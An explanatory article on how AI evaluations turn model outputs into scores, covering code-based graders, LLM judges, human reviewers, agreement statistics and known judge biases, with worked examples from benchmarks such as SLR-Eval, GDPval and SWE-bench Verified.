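# Human and automated grading in AI evaluation: reliability and reviewer behaviour

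## How an evaluation turns AI outputs into scores

In an AI evaluation, an AI system receives a set of tasks, and a grading procedure turns its outputs into scores. Most current evaluations test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and agents, which are LLMs that use tools and work through many steps on their own. These systems produce text and code far faster than anyone can read it, so evaluators divide the grading between people and programs. The sequence from task to reported score is called an evaluation pipeline.

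Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, write that benchmark scores shape decisions about which agents to release, fund and deploy. Those decisions rest on a chain of inferences from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in practice, and from usefulness to safe deployment. A grading error undermines the first inference, on which the others depend. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that nine countries and the EU drew up for outside evaluators.

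### One task from prompt to score

Much of the working vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript records everything that happened during the trial, including tool calls and intermediate reasoning. The outcome is the state of the world after the trial. An agent may end a trial by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

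*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents review design proposals for real open-source software, describes one task in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The task concerns a proposal for "gang scheduling" in Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to the machines in a cluster. Gang scheduling means starting a group of linked programs together or not at all. Without it, if two groups each need four graphics processors and the cluster has only four, each group can take two and wait indefinitely for the other to release the rest.

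The prompt instructs the agent to act as an expert maintainer, list every deficiency in the proposal that it can support, and suggest a concrete revision for each. The agent works offline in a copy of the project frozen at the date of the proposal, so it cannot look up what the human experts later said. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, submitted 32 deficiencies, each with a revision.

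Those 32 pairs are then graded against a rubric of 70 yes/no criteria. Each criterion describes either a flaw that Kubernetes experts raised in their public review or a fix they settled on. Three LLMs drafted the criteria from the record of that review, other LLM passes merged and tidied them, and two researchers checked each one against the record. Across the whole benchmark, the researchers revised, split, merged or dropped 412 of 1,709 criteria.

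Three LLM judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, graded every criterion three times. A verdict is +1 if the agent's answer satisfies the criterion, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and the criterion's score is the median of the nine verdicts. The agent suggested removing a setting in the proposal that let each application choose its own waiting time. The experts had removed it too, and all nine verdicts were +1. Another criterion required the agent to notice that such a setting lets one job hoard resources. The agent got no credit for that criterion because it had reached the right fix for a different reason. It also proposed making the list of groups unchangeable, whereas the experts had kept group sizes adjustable. All nine verdicts on that criterion were −1, so it scored −1. On another criterion, only three of the nine verdicts were −1, and the median was 0.

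Weights of 1 to 3 turn these verdicts into one number. The waiting-time topic has four criteria with weights 2, 2, 2 and 3, of which the agent satisfied the first and the last, for a score of (2 + 3) / 9 = 0.556. Topics combine into branches in the same way, and the four main branches give

(3 × 0.380 + 3 × 0.561 + 2 × 0.778 + 2 × 0.436) / 10 = 0.525.

The mean over all 58 tasks, which is the figure shown on the leaderboard, was 0.447, the best result among 23 agents. Some scoring choices affect the results more than others. Dropping the penalty for contradictions raises agents' scores by 0.026 to 0.082, while using equal weights leaves the ranking of agents almost unchanged.

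As a final check on the grades, two people regraded 28 of the benchmark's 1,334 responses, covering 852 criteria, without seeing the judges' verdicts or each other's. The other responses, about 98% of the total, have only a machine grade.

### Three kinds of grader

A code-based grader runs fixed checks, such as comparing an answer with a stored string, running unit tests on submitted code, or looking for a booking in a database. It is fast, cheap and reproducible, and it suits software well because code either passes its tests or fails them. Anthropic says such graders are typically brittle, failing correct answers that take an unexpected form.

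An LLM judge is a language model that scores an output against a rubric or compares two outputs. It can grade free-form answers that string matching can't. It costs more than grading with code and may give different results for the same output. Its users have to calibrate it against human graders before they can trust it.

Human graders, particularly subject experts, remain the usual standard of comparison, but they are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks of nonexperts and an LLM judge with those of experts on school students' essays and AI-written answers to biology questions. The nonexperts needed about six minutes per essay and five per biology answer. The LLM judge, given a single rubric prompt, came somewhat closer than the nonexperts to the experts' marks on the essays and about as close on the biology. It took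 an estimated thousandth of the time and money, or less. Even at crowd-work rates, the nonexperts would have cost over 400 times as much as the LLM. The pilot had only three graders per subject and used models such as GPT-4.1 that newer ones have since overtaken, so these ratios are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The study also didn't test whether an LLM could replace experts, because their marks served as the reference labels.

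Modern benchmarks require so many grading decisions that most are automated. *SLR-Eval* needed 39,698 decisions on whether a response met a criterion. At one minute each, one person would need about 660 hours to make them once, and the LLM judges made them nine times. Anthropic advises using code where possible, LLM judges where the task requires flexibility, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

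### How people and programs share the work

In the most common arrangement, an automated grader scores every response and people label a sample. For *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) collected 21,600 responses to requests involving research misconduct, had LLM judges decide whether each response complied or refused, and asked three people to label 1,000 of them. A sample graded by both people and machines is called a calibration set, and it shows how far the automated grades differ from the human ones. The Network's guidance calls for this comparison, on a representative sample, whenever an evaluator scores automatically. Evaluators can also use the error rates from the comparison to correct the overall score, with formulas given later.

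In some evaluations, people check the automated grades directly. Anthropic says its staff regularly read transcripts alongside the grades to see whether a failed agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper from the British and American government AI institutes, treats whether the evaluation worked as intended as a separate research question. Such checks are possible only if the pipeline keeps the evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision together with the agent's submission.

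People can also decide only the hard cases. For SLR-Eval's rubrics, three LLMs proposed a weight for each of 2,481 items, and a majority vote settled all but 32, on which all three differed. Researchers decided those 32 and also inspected the majority weights. A program can also check human grading by regrading items that people have already labelled and returning the disagreements for a second look. This is useful because human graders make errors too, and Dev and colleagues caution against treating human labels as beyond question.

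### Reliability and validity

A grade's usefulness depends on two separate properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same output agree. Validity is how well the grade measures what it is meant to measure.

A grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results from their code, was reliable but inaccurate. When the stored answer was 96.124991…, it rejected "96.12". It would have done so every time, but the verdict was wrong if the question was whether the agent had reproduced the result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on this benchmark and 95% after repairs. Rigid grading was only one of the problems. Some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly, and the second run also gave the model a less restrictive set of tools and instructions. Some tasks at METR,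 an independent evaluation organisation, had a similar fault. They told agents to reach a stated threshold, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction consistently lost marks.

If an LLM judge's numerical marks scatter randomly a point or two around the correct mark, their average over a thousand essays will be accurate, but the mark for any single essay will be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues list several sources of such variation in grading, including judges with a random element and reference answers that change over time.

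Repeatability and agreement with people need separate tests because a judge can have one without the other. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, tests its LLM judge for both. To measure repeatability, it had the judge grade the same submissions, covering 556 rubric items, in three fresh sessions. To measure agreement with people, it compared the judge's verdicts on 732 items with labels that human annotators had agreed on, and 96.86% matched. Agreement among several judges can't replace either test. The nine verdicts in SLR-Eval were unanimous on 85.79% of decisions, but according to its appendix, judgements from the same model can share that model's errors.

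Matching human labels is only partial evidence of validity, since the rubric may measure the wrong thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from the one they set out to measure.

### Counting agreement and errors

The human check in SLR-Eval shows how evaluators quantify this. The counts below follow from the rates SLR-Eval reports for one of its two reviewers. The panel's verdict is the majority of the nine LLM verdicts.

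| | Reviewer: criterion met | Reviewer: not met | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel: criterion met | 181 | 10 | 191 |
| Panel: not met | 55 | 606 | 661 |
| Total | 236 | 616 | 852 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two sides gave the same verdict: (181 + 606) / 852, or 92.4%. Some of that would have arisen by luck. The panel marked 22.4% of criteria as met and the reviewer 27.7%, so if each had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.224 × 0.277 + 0.776 × 0.723 = 62.3% of items. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

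kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.924 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623) = 0.80.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Neither figure shows whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. To measure that, the evaluator has to treat one side's labels as the reference. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a grader passes; with the reviewer's labels as reference, the panel's is 181 / 236, or 77%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 606 / 616, or 98%. The panel was stricter than this reviewer, withholding credit in 55 of their 65 disagreements. Measured against the other reviewer, who gave credit more freely, the same panel verdicts have a sensitivity of 69%. Strictness of this sort lowers every agent's score but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. On 14 tasks where two agents competed,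 the panel put them in the same order as one reviewer 12 times and as the other 11 times.

When a grader picks out items for a person to examine, the useful figure is precision, the share of flagged items that turn out to be real problems. If every "not met" verdict in the table counts as a flag, precision is 606 / 661, or 92%. Precision depends heavily on how common problems are. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good outputs and fails 90% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it raises 475 flags, of which 450 are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 are bad, it raises 67 flags, of which 18 are right, so nearly three-quarters of the flags a reviewer checks are false alarms.

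Percent agreement is also misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a human reviewer fails five of 100 outputs and an LLM judge also fails five, but a different five. They agree on 90% of the outputs, even though the judge missed every bad output and all five of its flags are false alarms. Chance alone would produce 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. A program that passed every output would reach 95% agreement. This situation is usual in safety testing, where most outputs may be harmless and the test is meant to find the few that are not.

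Kappa exposes this problem, but under the same conditions it can be very low even when raw agreement is high. Cicchetti and Feinstein described this paradox in 1990, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) cites it as the reason for leaving kappa out of its results. In one of that paper's validation sets, people agreed on 49 of 50 items. If all 49 had carried the same label, kappa would have been zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures so that readers can tell whether a low figure comes from an inconsistent judge or from lopsided labels.

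*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa measures the wrong thing, because someone choosing a judge needs to know how accurate it is on both good and bad outputs, not how consistent it is with another grader. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 87.5% for the SLR-Eval panel and 47% for the judge that missed all five bad outputs, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The argument is persuasive when there is good reason to treat the reference labels as correct, but when two competent people would label the same output differently, agreement is still all that can be measured.

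Kappas are also hard to compare across benchmarks because chance agreement differs. The two LLM judges in SciIntBench agreed on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.942. In SLR-Eval, 94.1% of verdict pairs agreed, only about two points less, but the kappa (in Fleiss's version, for more than two graders) was 0.836. Calculated from these figures, chance agreement was about 36% in SciIntBench and 64% in SLR-Eval, which accounts for much of the gap between the kappas.

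An evaluator can avoid part of the difficulty by sampling equal numbers of outputs that the judge passed and failed. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare paperwork, uses an LLM judge for 30.7% of its subtasks. To check the judge, two people each reviewed 30 subtasks it had passed and 30 it had failed. They agreed with the judge in 112 of 120 reviews, or 93.3%. Because the judge's verdicts were evenly split, chance agreement was 50%, so a judge that passed everything or guessed could not have come near 93.3%. However, a sample balanced this way no longer mirrors the full set of outputs, so its error rates need reweighting before they can be applied to the overall score.

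### Limits on the reviewer

All these calculations assume that the reviewer examined the output properly before labelling it. Reading transcripts is tedious, and Anthropic names fatigue and patchy coverage among its drawbacks. Four terms from the study of judgement describe how reviewers can fall short of a full check. Bounded attention is the limit on the time and concentration a reviewer can give to a queue of items. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a full check with a quick cue, such as taking a long and orderly answer for a correct one. Satisficing is stopping at the first answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best. Automation bias is accepting a machine's verdict with less checking than the evidence warrants.

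HealthAdminBench and SLR-Eval guarded against automation bias by hiding the judge's verdicts from their reviewers. This is practical for a one-off sample of 60 subtasks or 28 responses, but reviewers who routinely confirm or overturn machine grades usually see the grade from the start.

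## How far human graders agree with one another

Evaluators who test an LLM judge against human labels treat those labels as correct. But a second competent person, or the same one a month later, may grade the same output differently. If two experts agree on 71% of outputs and an LLM judge agrees with each of them on 71%, the judge agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other. These rates don't measure how often any of the three is right.

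Human grades differ for three main reasons. A grader may make a mistake, such as missing an error. Two careful graders may hold different standards. The criterion may also be so vague that more than one verdict is reasonable. Research on judgement has names for the resulting patterns, and *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies these names to LLMs. Occasion noise is a grader's inconsistency with their own earlier verdicts, level noise is a difference in average severity between graders, and pattern noise is a difference in how graders react to particular cases.

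### Grading the same output twice

Having the same person grade the same output twice reveals slips and tests intra-rater reliability. In *Consistency is Key*, a review of research on language processing, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that studies rarely report intra-rater reliability.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often graders repeat their own verdicts. Six physicians graded answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by LLMs, for correctness, relevance and disclosure of risks. At the end of the study, each physician regraded six answers from the beginning. When they graded whole answers and the marks were reduced to three levels, they repeated their own verdict 97.2% of the time on correctness, 86.1% on relevance and 47.2% on risk disclosure, which corresponds to 35, 31 and 17 verdicts out of 36. The sample is too small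 to give precise rates, but graders who change about half of their own verdicts are unlikely to agree reliably with one another.

Graders may change their verdicts because of fatigue or haste, or because a criterion is vague. A physician, for example, may have no fixed view of how much warning an answer should contain. Repeat grading measures the combined inconsistency from all these causes. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), which studied photographs rather than AI outputs, annotators' scores correlated 0.79 on average with their own earlier scores and 0.67 with other people's. Much of the disagreement between those annotators would therefore have remained even if they had all shared one standard. Whole software projects show similar instability, with maintainers re-approving only 68% of human-written patches.

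### Different standards among experts

Differences in severity can be large even when graders see roughly the same merits. Four people rated 398 proposals for *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams working with and without generative AI. The strictest gave an average mark of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36. The usual statistic for such data is Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of graders and, on a numerical scale, can count large gaps as worse than small ones:

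alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and it was close to zero here because it treats a difference in severity as disagreement. Yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated between 0.35 and 0.55, so they partly agreed on which teams had done better. An evaluator can subtract a constant difference in severity if the graders have marked comparable sets of outputs. Pattern noise has no such correction, though averaging reduces it. If one grader's scores have reliability R, the average of k graders has reliability

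kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

known as the Spearman–Brown formula. For a single rater in this experiment the figure was 0.17, and for the average of all four it was 0.44.

The best-known test of expert agreement on AI outputs comes from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, with one by a human professional, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. The score was 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts with scores H₁ and H₂ was

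1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of gradings. Opposite preferences count as 0, and a tie against a preference counts as 0.5. Experts agreed with one another at a rate of 70.8%, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them at 65.7%.

The formula does not correct for chance. Two graders choosing at random between the human and the model would score 50%, and two choosing at random among all three options would score 55.6%. The experts scored 15 to 21 points above these baselines. The automated grader's 5-point shortfall is a quarter to a third of that margin, so it looks less minor once chance is taken into account. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out kappa and alpha because their scores are ordinal, but alpha has an ordinal version.

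Vague instructions explain little of the disagreement, since experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified. But the graders had to decide what made one deliverable better than another, and they often weighed style, format and appearance along with correctness. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, so two experts with different priorities could rank those models differently without either making a mistake.

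Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work the experts could more easily tell from a professional's. The verdicts on those models were also more lopsided, which by itself raises raw agreement. As models improve and the comparisons become closer, human agreement is likely to fall, as is the agreement rate an automated grader needs to match human graders.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of clinical AI outputs under rubrics from clinicians and from an LLM. In the first four experiments, clinicians' rankings agreed more with one another (median rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.57) than with the LLM's (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, they agreed with the LLM's at least as much as with one another. Agreement between clinicians and the LLM had risen slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.46, while agreement among clinicians had fallen by more, to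 between 0.38 and 0.43.

### Which people the judge agrees with

An automated grader's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an LLM, Qwen2.5-32B, rate them too. Across the four qualities, the LLM's correlation with the experts' average ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, while its correlation with the crowdworkers' average ranged from 0.03 to 0.07.

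Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so random clicking doesn't explain why the crowd disagreed with the experts. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the LLM did. Between the smallest model in the same family and the largest, 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

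The two panels had evidently responded to different things. Differences between the summarisation systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than would be expected by chance. The crowd's ratings varied with the source article. They were consistent but useless for ranking summarisation systems, and a reliability check would not have revealed the problem.

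Narayanan does not establish why the panels diverged. They differed in procedure as well as expertise, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. The comparison also does not prove that the experts were right. It does show that a judge's reported "correlation with human ratings" means little unless the report names the panel and describes how it worked, since on this dataset the same judge could appear well validated or worthless depending on the panel.

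Smaller changes in who annotates also affect agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators used the same guidelines to look for unstated premises and conclusions in political texts. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, depending mostly on who was in the group.

### Vague and concrete criteria

If ten people must say whether a comment is toxic and they split evenly between yes and no, they may hold opposite views, or all ten may think either answer is reasonable and have picked one only because the form requires it. The labels are identical in both cases. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish such forced choices from inattention and from real differences of interpretation. They recommend letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable,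 or adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for its use.

Requiring graders to choose one answer when several are reasonable affects which LLM an evaluator selects as a judge. An LLM that resolves ambiguous items the same way as the human graders will match their forced choices well, even if it differs from them on which answers are reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as judges of toxicity, the one selected by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

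Agreement on a loose criterion can be hard to interpret, as a small legal study shows. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared its analyses with the Court's and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively each handled the four steps of the legal test, such as whether the state's interference was lawful. Three LLM judges did the same. Alpha was 0.09 among the students and 0.41 among the LLM judges.

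Measured by alpha, the automated judges agreed with one another far better than the trained students did, but the spread of the marks may explain part of the gap. The students' marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were 4s and 5s, and lopsided marks depress alpha just as they do kappa. On whether a step was present at all, the students disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases and still had a kappa of 0.14. The judges' marks were more spread out for analyses written without legal guidance, which tends to raise alpha. On conciseness, the judges' alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

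Each judge's comprehensiveness scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. These correlations don't establish that the judges lack validity, because the students' average is itself unreliable. If a single student's marks have a reliability of about 0.09, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.23 for the average of three. The highest expected correlation with that average is the square root of its reliability, or 0.48. This ceiling is rough, since differences in severity also lower alpha, but a correlation of 0.33 is less poor against a maximum of about 0.48 than against a maximum of 1.

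The criteria in *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark of software design reviews, leave much less to graders' judgment. Deciding whether an agent proposed removing a particular setting is easier than deciding whether a legal analysis deserves a 4 or a 5. An LLM screened each criterion for ten qualities, including whether it made a single point and allowed a yes/no verdict, before people checked it. The two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 yes/no criteria (kappa 0.75). A single LLM verdict agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74). On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, the majority of the nine LLM verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time.

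The reviewers agreed as much as they did partly because they only had to decide whether an agent's suggestion matched something the project's experts had said. A sound criticism that the experts had never raised earned neither credit nor penalty, so nobody had to judge its merits. The professionals in GDPval, who had to make that kind of judgement, agreed less.

### Ratings without a settled preference

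This section has so far assumed that each grader has a view and that the grade records it more or less accurately. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption for the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that steers a model towards outputs people prefer. They extend the argument to benchmarks and to tests of LLM judges.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey question about politics months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because someone asked. Later work on decisions found that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. A third problem is that graders may interpret the same criterion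 differently, which repeat tests don't detect. If one grader takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent while they measure different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated near-identical items. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, scores on a 100-point scale differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the content was exactly the same. They attributed 25 of the 44 differences to the rater having no preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

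The strongest objection is that these people weren't paying attention, in which case clearer tasks and better screening would solve most of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. This makes general carelessness unlikely, but people may still have lost attention briefly when rating something they didn't care about, such as a greeting. The researchers also selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and sorted them by judging their content, so 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how many ratings lack an underlying preference. They say it is an open question how common this is more widely, and accept that people do have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

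Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reportedly reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful. The scale may explain some of that gap, because a person who gives nearly everything a very high score has little room to be inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which raters were right. The argument applies most strongly to evaluations where people score harm or choose the answer they prefer, and least to those where they check for a stated fact.

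### What more graders, discussion and finer criteria can repair

Averaging over more graders reduces the effect of slips and personal quirks. In SummEval, one crowdworker's coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.49, and the average of five reached 0.83, slightly above the three experts' 0.79. The extra crowdworkers made the average more precise but no closer to the experts' average. Averaging also can't create a preference, even though the ratings of a hundred people with no view about a greeting would still have a stable mean.

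Discussing marks, or even just seeing other people's, can raise agreement quickly. Alpha among the SummEval experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores. Some may have noticed real mistakes and others may simply have deferred; alpha would rise in either case. Because the second-round marks were no longer independent, 0.71 overstates how well a new expert working alone would agree with the panel. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a study of ordinary texts, two annotators who rated a subset a second time agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.68) more than with their own first scores. This suggests that they moved towards a common standard as well as correcting slips.

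*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to find labelling errors without requiring annotators to agree. Four annotators labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences and explained each label. They then judged whether their own and the others' explanations supported the labels. Labels that fail this check are probably errors, while conflicting labels that pass can be kept as legitimate variation. Self-review alone missed 92 of the 153 rejected "neutral" labels, which were rejected only on the combined judgement of the other annotators.

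Grading in finer detail raises agreement on some qualities and lowers it on others. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* graded answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table shows their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that assumes graders choosing at random would pick each option equally often. The two sentence-level figures come from scoring the same marks in different ways.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
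|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A grader can usually find a factual error in a single sentence, but relevance depends on how the sentences together address the question. Grading six sentences took almost twice as long as grading a whole answer (460 seconds against 239), although Bologna and colleagues found that grading three gave similar results in about the time it takes to grade a whole answer.

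Explicit rules don't guarantee agreement. Psychiatry adopted detailed diagnostic criteria because clinicians disagreed so often. Yet in field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, was between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three, as *Not Self-Decidable* recounts.

The physicians found risk disclosure hard to grade under both designs because they had to notice what an answer left out. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. Graders would then answer a question much like those in SLR-Eval, and the remaining disagreement would be over which risks belong on the list.

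## Where automated graders go wrong

A code-based grader measures only what its checks cover. An LLM judge's verdicts can depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers and which model wrote them.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. Its grader counts a patch as a solution if it passes a set of unit tests. Project maintainers apply a broader standard because they have to maintain the code afterwards. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them in GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and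 did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers re-approved 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34% approval would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

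The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never approve a bad patch. The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way. If the true rate were 55%, the study's averages would still give a gap of about 16 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because the code quality was poor, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a functional failure. The approval rate barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many failures shifted from test failures to rejections for code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The tests rarely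 rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had been rejected.

The review was not fully realistic. The maintainers lacked their projects' usual automated checks, and the researchers told them that the patches had passed tests, which may have made them less careful. The researchers also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. But the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback, so the result doesn't set a limit on what they can do. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

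There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is widening. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How a judge's prompt becomes a score

An LLM judge receives one prompt containing instructions, the original task, one or more outputs, the grading criteria and a required answer format. A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply. A typical prompt for comparing two answers tells the judge to be impartial, explain its choice briefly and finish with the letter A or B in double brackets. If the reply doesn't follow the format, the program can't extract a verdict. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, found that about 9.7% of their judges' outputs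 were malformed or missing.

Seemingly minor choices in the prompt, such as the grading scale, can change the scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs marked the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. Agreement between the average human mark and the average LLM mark was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, though the best scale varied by benchmark. In a larger test of the LLMs alone, Li and colleagues converted each LLM's marks to a common range and compared them across scales. The marks agreed closely for sentence similarity and toxicity, but much less for summaries and open-ended chatbot answers, so the scale had affected the LLMs' judgements on those tasks.

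Reordering the items in a rubric prompt can also change which answer an automated grader ranks first. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), this happened on 15% to 41% of prompts.

### Position and length

An evaluator can test for position bias without human labels by showing a judge the same two outputs in both orders. The order can't affect which output is better, so if the judge's preference changes, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

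Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested whether LLM judges change their preference when the order of two summaries is swapped. Four LLMs summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judged the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, their choice changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on where the article appeared in the prompt. Random choices would change in 50% of pairs. The comparisons were hard because the summaries were almost the same length and very similar in content. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and making the judges reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

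Other judges show much less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. The share of wins for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. This measure can understate the problem, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others may still come out near 50%.

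Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same result every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability above 0.95, even though each chose the first answer at a rate more than 10 points away from 50%.

Swapping the order of the answers also helps identify untrustworthy verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers for which the correct choice was known. A judge's original verdict was correct 60% to 69% of the time when its preference stayed the same after the swap, and 47% to 51% of the time, about chance, when it did not.

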